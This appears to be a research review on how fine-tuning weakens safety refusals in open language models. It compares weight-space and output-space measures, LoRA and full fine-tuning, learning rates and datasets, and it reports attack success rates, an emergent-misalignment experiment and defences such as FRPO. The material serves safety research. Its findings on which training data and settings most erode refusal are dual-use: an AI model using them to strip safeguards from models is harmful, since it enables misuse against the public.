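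The main experiment fine-tuned two small aligned models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
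| 100 grade-school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for conflict with safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, after LoRA fine-tuning on either conversation summaries or maths problems.

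To relate the damage to geometry, they defined an *overlap score*. It takes the total change in each weight matrix, ΔW, compresses it with the same random projection R, and computes

overlap = (RΔW)ᵀ F (RΔW)

Apart from a factor of ½, this is the KL formula applied to the compressed change. Under full fine-tuning, the score was high for the harmful answers and the two kinds of bad advice, and much lower for the harmless data.

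That separation is of limited use, because a developer could recognize bad medical advice by reading it. The score worked less well on harmless-looking data, where a warning would help most. The chosen Alpaca examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but their overlap was not clearly different from that of the harmless datasets. Maths problems brought Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 for risky financial advice, although Springer and colleagues class them as low-overlap data.

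With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. The paper suggests two possible explanations but tests neither. LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weight matrices, making the Fisher information of the original model a poor guide, or curvature coupling may matter more when updates are restricted.

They also present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. But it is calculated from the weight change that fine-tuning produces, so the developer has to fine-tune the model first and could simply test its refusals. A larger update also raises the score even if its direction stays the same.

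The most important limitation is that the experiment provides no evidence for the theory's claim that the training path bends towards the sensitive directions. A path that pointed towards them from the beginning could also end with a high overlap. The experiment does support the view that overlap with these directions does harm.

### Keeping and removing the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the directions that matter for safety also matter for anything else. They used five models: Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), Llama 2 (7 billion), and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). For each weight matrix, they subtracted the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's and found the main directions of the difference, which are the directions in which alignment had changed the matrix most.

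They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each total update within the main alignment directions, added it back to the aligned model, and measured the effect. As a control, they did the same with the same number of random directions. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, keeping only those directions should preserve much of the harmful update's effect and little of the maths update's.

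For both kinds of training, the share of an update's squared length that lay in the alignment directions was about the same as in random ones, but the effects on behavior differed. In the smallest Qwen model, fine-tuning on maths raised accuracy from 47% to 61%. Keeping a quarter of the directions gave 53% if they were alignment directions (43% of the full gain) and 50% if they were random (21%). The table gives the same calculation for every model, based on the paper's scores.

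| Model | Maths gain kept, alignment directions | Maths gain kept, random | Harm kept, alignment directions | Harm kept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful training equally. The two smallest models support this, since their alignment directions were about twice as effective as random ones for both harm and maths. In the three larger models, the alignment directions were at least 2.5 times as effective as random ones for harm, but not much better, or even worse, for maths. The maths figures are rough, because the paper rounds accuracy to whole percentage points and a difference of one point can change a figure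 in the table by up to 14. Still, the larger models show some sign of directions that matter more for safety than for maths.

This doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety. Alignment also teaches a model to hold a conversation, and harmful answers resemble ordinary conversation more than worked maths problems do. A harmless dataset of general conversation would have been a useful third comparison.

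They also ran the reverse test, training on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful data and removing the alignment directions from the update. Removing more of these directions lowered both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Compared with removing random directions, it lowered accuracy more and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. MMLU accuracy stayed stable and the models rarely refused harmless requests, so neither a general collapse nor indiscriminate refusal explains the result.

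Finally, they compared the main directions of different updates. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most. This counts against a safety subspace, because alignment and harmful training should both act on such a subspace, in opposite ways. The evidence is weaker than that from the projections, because the maths and harmful updates may overlap more simply because of their shared origin. Both came from the same aligned model and the same training settings, while Meta or Alibaba had produced the alignment update by a different and much longer process.

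### What "not linearly distinct" rules out

The projections are evidence against the popular idea that harmful training uses the main directions of the alignment update while useful training doesn't need them. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same in models they had trained only for safety, and in one trained with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. A developer who simply blocks these directions should expect to lose some of the benefit of fine-tuning too.

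A smaller safety subspace could still exist, because the projections were coarse. Even the narrowest setting keeps 1% of the output directions, or 40 directions for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. Each can combine with all 4,096 inputs, so the subspace still has 163,840 dimensions in that one matrix. A few directions specific to refusal could lie inside it and have little effect on the average result. The method also treats each matrix separately, so it would miss a direction made up of a specific combination of changes across many layers.

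The projections also did not use the Fisher information for refusals, which Springer and colleagues use to define their sensitive directions. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only linear subspaces, so safety could still occupy a curved region. Using other coordinates might also help. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) re-expresses the weights in coordinates based on safety data before choosing what to protect.

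Their conclusion is also compatible with experiments, such as those by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, that change refusal by pushing a model's internal states in one direction. Those experiments show that a direction controls refusal in one particular model, but not that it controls nothing else or that it keeps its role after fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared internal states, and found that two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with maths prompts. But high overlap does not prove that a model fails to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because two sets of prompts can share 99 of their 100 main directions, for an overlap of 0.99, and differ completely in the last one.

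Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether published methods for locating safety weights find the same weights when the harmful requests change. They applied the methods to ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of weights found in all ten by the number found in any. For three of the scoring methods, the result was between 0.28 and 0.72, well above chance, which would give almost zero when a method selects only a few percent of the weights. But when they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary requests, this overlap fell sharply, in one case from 0.58 to 0.19, so the weights found consistently are largely ones that ordinary requests also depend on.

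### Sensitive for safety, but not only for safety

Low-rank sensitivity, the first part of Springer and colleagues' condition, requires refusal to depend on few directions, but those directions can also be useful for maths. Ponkshe and colleagues' results concern whether directions are used only for refusal, and don't establish how many directions refusal depends on. Refusal can therefore depend on a few directions that other abilities also use. In Wei and colleagues' pruning experiment, for example, removing the weights most important for refusal also destroyed ordinary accuracy.

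The conflict is over initial orthogonality. If maths and refusal share sensitive directions, training on maths will probably move the weights along them from the first step, and no bending is needed to explain the damage. In the model with two weights, adding a small term 0.01y to the fine-tuning loss gives training an immediate reason to lower y. By time t, y has then fallen by about

0.01t + ½t²

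The immediate push accounts for most of the fall until t = 0.02, after which the bending does. Both effects could occur in a real model, and their relative size would have to be measured. Shared directions are the simpler explanation and have more direct evidence.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about protection. If training bends into a fixed set of directions, removing those directions from every update should stop it, because the weights could never move along them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar test for emergent misalignment instead of lost refusals. Removing a relevant subspace from the weight gradients left the rate of misaligned answers at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal, but removing the same subspace from the model's internal states prevented the behavior. The comparison is imperfect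 because the two experiments trained different parts of the network. Still, the weights could not have curved into the removed directions, so training must have produced the same behavior in another way, much as it did when Wei and colleagues froze two thirds of Llama 2.

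## Distance in weights and distance in outputs: supervised and reinforcement learning compared

If training can reach the same harmful behavior through different weights, then changes in a model's outputs may predict what it will lose better than changes in its weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two kinds of measure and found that change in outputs predicted forgetting much better. It also proposes an explanation for why reinforcement learning usually harms a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. However, the paper did not test refusal, and later experiments found cases where its measure predicts poorly.

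### Which distance predicts forgetting

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model fixed answers to imitate, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and learns from a score for each one. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning, they scored each answer only as right or wrong and added no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test.

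With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on the old tasks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, which was worst for maths.

The researchers needed hundreds of complete training runs to compare possible predictors of forgetting, so they used a much smaller experiment. They trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, such as "4" for a picture of an 8, so many different patterns of output were equally accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a curve fitted to each predictor.

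| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the new model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
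| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

In some runs the weights moved a long way and the model forgot little, while in others the opposite happened. The low score for the Fisher-weighted distance is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task, where this distance should approximate the KL divergence for small changes. The weights may have moved too far for the approximation to hold.

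They also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Many weights stayed the same only because their updates were too small for the 16-bit number format to record. With 32-bit numbers, this rounding effect disappeared and the models performed identically.

All the scores in the table come from the digit network. For the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71, and there is no matching figure for weight distance.

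A further experiment is better evidence than these correlations that the change in outputs matters. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct output pattern closest to the network's original one and used it to generate training labels. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as that network had shown, so the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

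### Why learning from its own answers keeps a model close

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The starting model gives them with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, the wrong ones are discarded, and the model is trained on the rest. Discarding C leaves A and B in their original ratio, so the training data are 75% A and 25% B. A model that learns this mixture perfectly always answers the question correctly and still gives A three times as often as B.

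No other model that is always right is closer to the starting one. Let p be the starting model's probabilities, p(S) the total probability of the right answers, and q the mixture that remains after discarding the wrong ones. For any distribution r that contains only right answers,

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − log p(S)

where KL(r‖p) averages over answers drawn from r. The second term is the same for every r, and the first is zero only when r equals q. The smallest possible divergence is therefore −log 0.8, or 0.22. A supervised dataset in which every answer is B would also make the model always right, but at a divergence of −log 0.2, or 1.61.

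The difference remains when KL is averaged over the starting model's answers, the version that best predicted forgetting. If the first model still answers C 1% of the time, and the second still answers A and C 1% of the time each, their divergences from the starting model are 0.43 and 2.74.

Real reinforcement learning repeats this process, each time sampling from the latest version of the model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the process converges to the closest model that is always right, under conditions that they acknowledge neural networks don't fully meet. One condition is that each round fits the kept answers almost perfectly, whereas actual training takes small steps. A would then gain on B because it supplies three times as many examples, but even a model that always answered A would have a divergence of only 0.51.

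They tested the explanation by training the model on the chemistry questions with four methods. Two used answers the model generated during training, and two used fixed answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also had the model learn from wrong answers. The model forgot less with both methods that used its own answers, so learning from wrong answers does not explain the difference.

### Forward and reverse KL

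*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion weights. Its supervised runs used correct answers from a larger Llama model. "Drop" in the table is the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks the model was not being trained for. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
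|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The drop includes two safety tests, but averages them with ordinary ones, so it doesn't reveal how much refusal either method cost.

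Their explanation uses KL divergence differently, to measure distance from an ideal model π* that has learned the new task and kept its old abilities. Supervised training minimizes the *forward* divergence KL(π*‖π), which is large if π rarely gives an answer that the ideal model often gives. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimizes the *reverse* divergence KL(π‖π*), which is large if π often gives an answer that the ideal model rarely gives. Forward KL should therefore make a model cover everything the ideal model does, while reverse KL allows it to concentrate on one part. By this reasoning, supervised training should cause less forgetting.

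Chen, Razin and colleagues found that this is true in a very simple case. They represented the old ability and the new task as separate bell curves, and the model as a single bell curve that began on top of the old one. They trained the model with each method until its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9. By then, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL.

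The result reversed when the model consisted of two bell curves, one on the old ability and one between the old ability and the new task. Reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new task and left the first largely intact. Forward KL took probability away from the first curve, and overlap with the old ability fell by 0.12. Language models can produce many kinds of output, so the two-curve case is probably the better analogy. However, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was farther away.

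The supervised model in this simulation saw only examples of the new task. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), training with forward KL on new data alone drives the share of old behavior to zero in a similar two-part model, while mixing in a fraction λ of old examples preserves a share λ. The reverse KL objective in that analysis has a target that already includes the old behavior, so some of reinforcement learning's advantage in these simplified models comes from having the old behavior in the target.

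In the language models, removing the penalty for diverging from the starting model had little effect on forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Forgetting depended more on how recently the model had generated its training answers. Supervised training still caused severe forgetting when it used correct answers that the starting model had generated before training began, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch mostly prevented it.

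This qualifies Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers does little harm to refusal. The learning rate may explain the difference, because Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that a lower rate reduced forgetting, though the model then improved less on the new task.

### Where KL predicts forgetting poorly

Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, but KL was less useful for ranking the supervised runs. After training on MMLU questions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points when it learned from its own initial answers, compared with a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points when it learned from the larger model's answers.

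The correlation may understate the relationship, because it combines tasks on which KL has very different scales. Divergences reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 61 on the other two tasks. Each divergence estimate also used only 100 examples.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports more directly conflicting results. On one dataset of new knowledge, a larger KL divergence correlated with more forgetting in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six runs, so neither result is reliable alone, but together they make it doubtful that one law covers all kinds of fine-tuning.

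### Safety and KL after training on maths

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured safety directly, using a safety reward between 0 and 1 for how harmless a model's responses to harmful requests were. They first gave Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights extra safety training through reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with various learning rates, one or two epochs, and both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

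The safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though larger models kept more of the reward. Most runs stayed below a divergence of 0.3 per token, and around that level helpfulness nearly collapsed as well. In a second experiment with 48 combinations of settings on Mistral, most divergences were between 0.02 and 0.3. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to keep the divergence mostly below 0.3, but safety declines well before it reaches that level.

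Their remedy, called FRPO, changes the safety training so that the model can better withstand later fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the model's average reward r. FRPO instead maximizes the lowest average reward that any model within a chosen KL distance ρ could have. Solving for that worst case replaces the average reward on each prompt with

−λ log(average of e^(−r/λ))

A smaller λ gives more weight to the worst answers. Suppose one model gets a reward of 0.9 for every answer, and another gets 1 for 90% of its answers and 0 for the rest. Both average 0.9, but at λ = 0.2 their FRPO scores are 0.90 and 0.45. The second model scores lower because fine-tuning could make its existing bad answers more common without moving the model far.

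The best λ is roughly s/√(2ρ), where s is the standard deviation of the reward. With s = 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, λ is between 0.09 and 0.35, and Sabbaghi and colleagues used 0.2. After fine-tuning on GSM8K or Alpaca, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than models that had received ordinary reinforcement learning on the same safety data. Less learning does not explain the difference, since fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.7% to 56.2% with FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% without it.

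The method also protected an ability unrelated to safety. Two versions of a Qwen maths model scored 73.0% on a maths test before they were trained on code. Afterwards, the FRPO version scored 64.5% on the maths test and the ordinary version 42.3%, while their coding scores were almost equal. That result used the best of seven values of λ, though the formula had also predicted that value.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried a method that guards against the worst weight change within a given Euclidean radius. It preserved more safety than ordinary training but less than FRPO. This is evidence for measuring distance in outputs rather than weights, but they used the weight-space method's default radius, and a better radius might have narrowed the gap.

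### Reinforcement learning can also reduce safety

Reinforcement learning has tended to cause little forgetting, but it can still weaken refusal. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used it to make their models more helpful, safety declined in all of them, including those trained with FRPO. Responses became longer, including harmful ones, which also contained more detail.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each training stage. The Instruct and Think series each went through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Think was trained to reason at length before answering. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The unsafe rate is the share of final answers that a Claude model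 judged to give real help with a harmful request.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, supervised | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, supervised | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
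| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, following instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |

On SORRY-Bench, a list of harmful requests, reinforcement learning starting from the same pretrained model produced unsafe rates between 10.3% and 55.7%. The data and the reward evidently matter more than the general method. In the Instruct and Think series, the supervised stage came with by far the largest improvement, even though supervised training led to more forgetting in the other experiments.

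These results don't test the KL explanation directly, because Latif and colleagues report no divergences for the checkpoints. The pretrained model also received its prompts in a different format, and the rise to 55.7% may partly reflect that the model got better at answering questions in general. Small differences in the table are unreliable, since a repeat test of the supervised Instruct model gave 3.9% on SORRY-Bench instead of 3.0%.

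### What a small distance guarantees

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that safety can collapse even when a model's weights stay close to those of the aligned model. The guarantee based on random noise holds only for weight changes smaller than those most fine-tuning makes.

A small KL divergence gives a more useful guarantee than a small distance in weights, but only for the kind of prompt used to measure it. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any type of response to at most √(KL/2). If the divergence between two models' complete responses to harmful requests averages 0.02, their average refusal rates on those requests differ by at most 10 percentage points. This assumes that the models sample their responses instead of always picking the most probable token.

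KL per token can be small even when it is measured on harmful prompts and the model's behavior on them has changed greatly. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability that a model opens with a refusal from 99% to 1%, but doesn't change how the model continues from any given opening. The divergence for the whole response is 0.98 × log 99, or about 4.5. Averaged over a 200-token answer, that is 0.023 per token, near the bottom of the range that Sabbaghi and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning. This kind of change is plausible because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

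KL on the new task can completely fail to reflect the change, unless behavior on that task and on harmful requests happens to change together. Shenfeld and colleagues found that new-task KL often predicts the loss of general abilities, but they say they don't know the mechanism. Averaging KL over all user requests would help only a little. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the near-total loss of refusal in this example would add 0.0045 to the average divergence per response.

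To monitor refusal with KL, a developer should therefore measure the divergence on harmful requests, either over whole responses or over the opening tokens alone. Counting refusals is simpler, but KL can give an earlier warning.

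## LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods against full fine-tuning

Most people who adapt an open model train only a small share of its parameters. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) found 49,982 models with parameter-efficient settings on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and 48,007 of them used LoRA. The severe losses of refusal behavior in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 came from full fine-tuning, so they may overstate the risk of the way most people fine-tune.

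Guo and colleagues repeated that experiment with rank-32 LoRA, on 100 and on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, averaged over two seeds.

| Model | Version | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Align-256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
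| Llama 3.1 | Align-10k | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | As released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Align-256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Align-10k | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

LoRA had the lower rate in all twelve comparisons. With 100 examples, the gap was 49 to 73 percentage points, and both released models refused slightly more than before. With 5,000 examples, the gap narrowed to between 16 and 49 points, mainly because the LoRA models got worse. Full fine-tuning had already done most of its damage with 100 examples. Guo and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits early changes to the late layers where refusal fails, but that these changes add up over longer training.

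### Unequal settings

The two methods used different training settings. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 20, while LoRA used 0.0002 and batches of 32. Both made five passes through the data, so full fine-tuning made 25 updates on the small dataset and 1,250 on the large one, compared with 20 and 785 for LoRA.

LoRA's higher learning rate doesn't make up for this, because LoRA normally needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues set it at only four times, so by that standard their full fine-tuning was more aggressive than their LoRA training.

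The effect on knowledge supports this reading. In the released Llama, 785 updates with LoRA lowered the MMLU score by only 3 points, while 25 updates of full fine-tuning lowered it by 14. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left Llama barely above guessing. The comparison of 71.2% with 44.8% is therefore between a badly damaged model and a working one, and few developers would deploy the damaged model. The Qwen comparison is somewhat better, because the fully fine-tuned model kept about half of its margin over guessing. Its MMLU score after 5,000 examples was 50.6%, compared with 71.7% for the LoRA model.

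It is also unclear how much each model learned from Alpaca, because Guo and colleagues tested academic knowledge, reading comprehension and school science, but not the quality of answers to instructions like those in the training data. A LoRA adapter starts with no effect on the model and may still have little after 20 updates. The released Llama's MMLU score after 100 examples was 68.2%, almost the same as before. A model that has hardly changed will keep its refusals, but it will also have gained little from the training. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same 20 updates raised the attack success rate of Align-256 Llama from 0% to 24.5%.

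Suppose full fine-tuning raises a model's task score from 50% to 70% and its attack success rate from 5% to 40%, while LoRA raises them to 60% and 15%. LoRA's final attack success rate is much lower, but if the fully fine-tuned model also had a rate of 15% when its task score passed 60%, the two methods did the same harm for the same benefit, and the developer could have gotten LoRA's result by stopping full fine-tuning early.

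### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair test would compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal task scores, or plot the attack success rate against the task score for many runs of each. It should use the same starting model, training examples, prompt format, harmful requests and judge for both.

The learning rates should *not* be the same. The researchers should choose each method's rate through the same search, with the same number of attempts, on data that they keep apart from the final test. The reason is easiest to see in a model with one parameter x and the loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into

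x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If the curvature λ is 100, a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step. A rate of 0.03 turns an error x into (1 − 3)x = −2x, so the error doubles in size at every step. The best learning rate therefore falls as the curvature rises, and the curvature depends on which parameters a method trains.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, showed how much an untuned learning rate can distort comparisons. They tuned the learning rate separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants that earlier papers had presented as improvements. The best rates differed by up to a factor of ten, and variants with a larger top curvature generally needed lower rates. Once tuned, all ten methods performed within 1–2% of each other. Of 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants, 46 had reported results at a single fixed learning rate.

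Lee and colleagues measured task accuracy, but the problem affects safety comparisons too. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 2 on Alpaca at the same learning rate with ordinary LoRA and with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the strongest components of the original weights. At rank 16, the share of harmful responses was 23.7% with LoRA and 31.7% with PiSSA. Lee and colleagues found a lower best learning rate for PiSSA, so the shared rate may have been too high for it, and the result doesn't establish that PiSSA itself is less safe.

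LoRA's results also depend on which weight matrices get adapters. In their review of earlier work, Alderete and colleagues report that adapters on only two of the attention matrices did worse than full fine-tuning in a seven-billion-parameter model, but adapters on every linear layer matched it. Comparing methods also requires several runs of each. In a simulation they cite, comparisons with one run per method found an improvement that did not exist about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

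### A gap that disappeared after tuning

Alderete and colleagues met most of these conditions, although they did not study refusal. They trained two small models, each with about 400 million weights, to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 labeled prompts. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right like a chatbot. They ran most settings with 15 seeds.

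The first comparison used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, the usual tenfold ratio. On the encoder, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The criterion for equivalence, set beforehand, was that the 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie entirely within 2 points of zero. The interval ran from 1.2 to 3.0 points, so the equivalence test was inconclusive, although full fine-tuning was clearly somewhat better at these rates.

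They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate data. Both methods scored highest at a quarter of the original rate, but using the original rate lowered LoRA's score much more, by 3.4 points compared with 0.2 for full fine-tuning. At five times the original rate, LoRA's score fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning's fell only to 83.2%.

With the new learning rates and another 15 seeds each, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The interval for the difference ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, well within the margin. The standard deviation between LoRA runs also fell from 2.0 to 0.65 points, so a good learning rate made LoRA more predictable as well as more accurate.

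These models started from pretrained networks and learned only to label prompts, so they had no refusals to lose. The study therefore can't show that LoRA's advantage on refusal would also disappear. The difference it examined held across two architectures and 15 seeds, but on the encoder it was due to the learning rate, which many seeds alone would not have revealed. A safety study that uses one learning rate per method likewise can't separate the effect of the method from that of the rate. The experiment also suggests that the methods can learn a task equally well, at least a simple one, so a fair comparison of refusal should be possible.

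The results are also a reason to measure side effects separately from task performance. At the original rates, the two encoders differed by 2 points on the task, but the LoRA version wrongly flagged 37.9% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the fully fine-tuned one flagged 27.1%.

### Learning rate and refusal

Kwak and colleagues and *DataRx* both report that higher learning rates weaken refusal, but their results differ on whether a lower rate reduces performance. With better settings for full fine-tuning on Dolly, Kwak and colleagues cut Llama 2's attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6% without hurting its performance. Accumulating gradients over more batches before each update, which makes the updates fewer and smoother, also reduced the harm to safety.

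They found that at a learning rate of 0.00005, training diverged early and the attack success rate stayed high no matter how long training continued. Guo and colleagues used the same learning rate for full fine-tuning. The models and the amounts of data differed, so this doesn't prove that their learning rate was too high, but it suggests that the 75.4% for Llama may not be an unavoidable result of changing every weight.

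Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested LoRA on three aligned models and seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, coding and translation. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made all three models lose much more of their refusal behaviour on most tasks. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would choose the more harmful setting.

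The amount of training probably explains the disagreement. Kwak and colleagues trained for more epochs when they lowered the learning rate, so the model could still learn the task. Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch in their main experiments, and if they did the same at the lower rate, those models may have learned less. A low rate with longer training may therefore protect refusal without lowering the task score. Nobody has yet shown this for LoRA, since Kwak and colleagues' result comes from full fine-tuning.

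The starting model and the data also made a large difference. At the higher rate, Zhang and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 20.2% for Llama 3, 19.1% for Qwen 2.5 and 78.8% for Mistral, which had been by far the least safe before training. Of the seven tasks, grade-school maths did the most harm to Llama (31.0%) and the least to Qwen (15.6%). In Kwak and colleagues' experiments, training on 15,000 examples from Dolly or 50,000 from Alpaca gave attack success rates of 16.0% and 18.5%, while samples of the same sizes from ORCA, another instruction dataset, gave 0% and 0.2%. They found ORCA slightly more similar to safety data, but consider this too small to explain the difference.

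### Variation between runs

Every LoRA run starts with random numbers in one of its two matrices, and training uses the data in a random order. Fraser and colleagues measured how much this randomness matters by repeating each of their LoRA runs with five seeds. The widest range across seeds was nine percentage points, for a Llama model after four epochs on Dolly.

Part of the variation comes from the test, not training. When Fraser and colleagues gave one model the same 440 harmful requests five times, with some randomness in its word choice, the scores differed each time. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. More randomness raised the Llama models' average score but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The ranges for individual Llama runs overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run could have reached the opposite conclusion.

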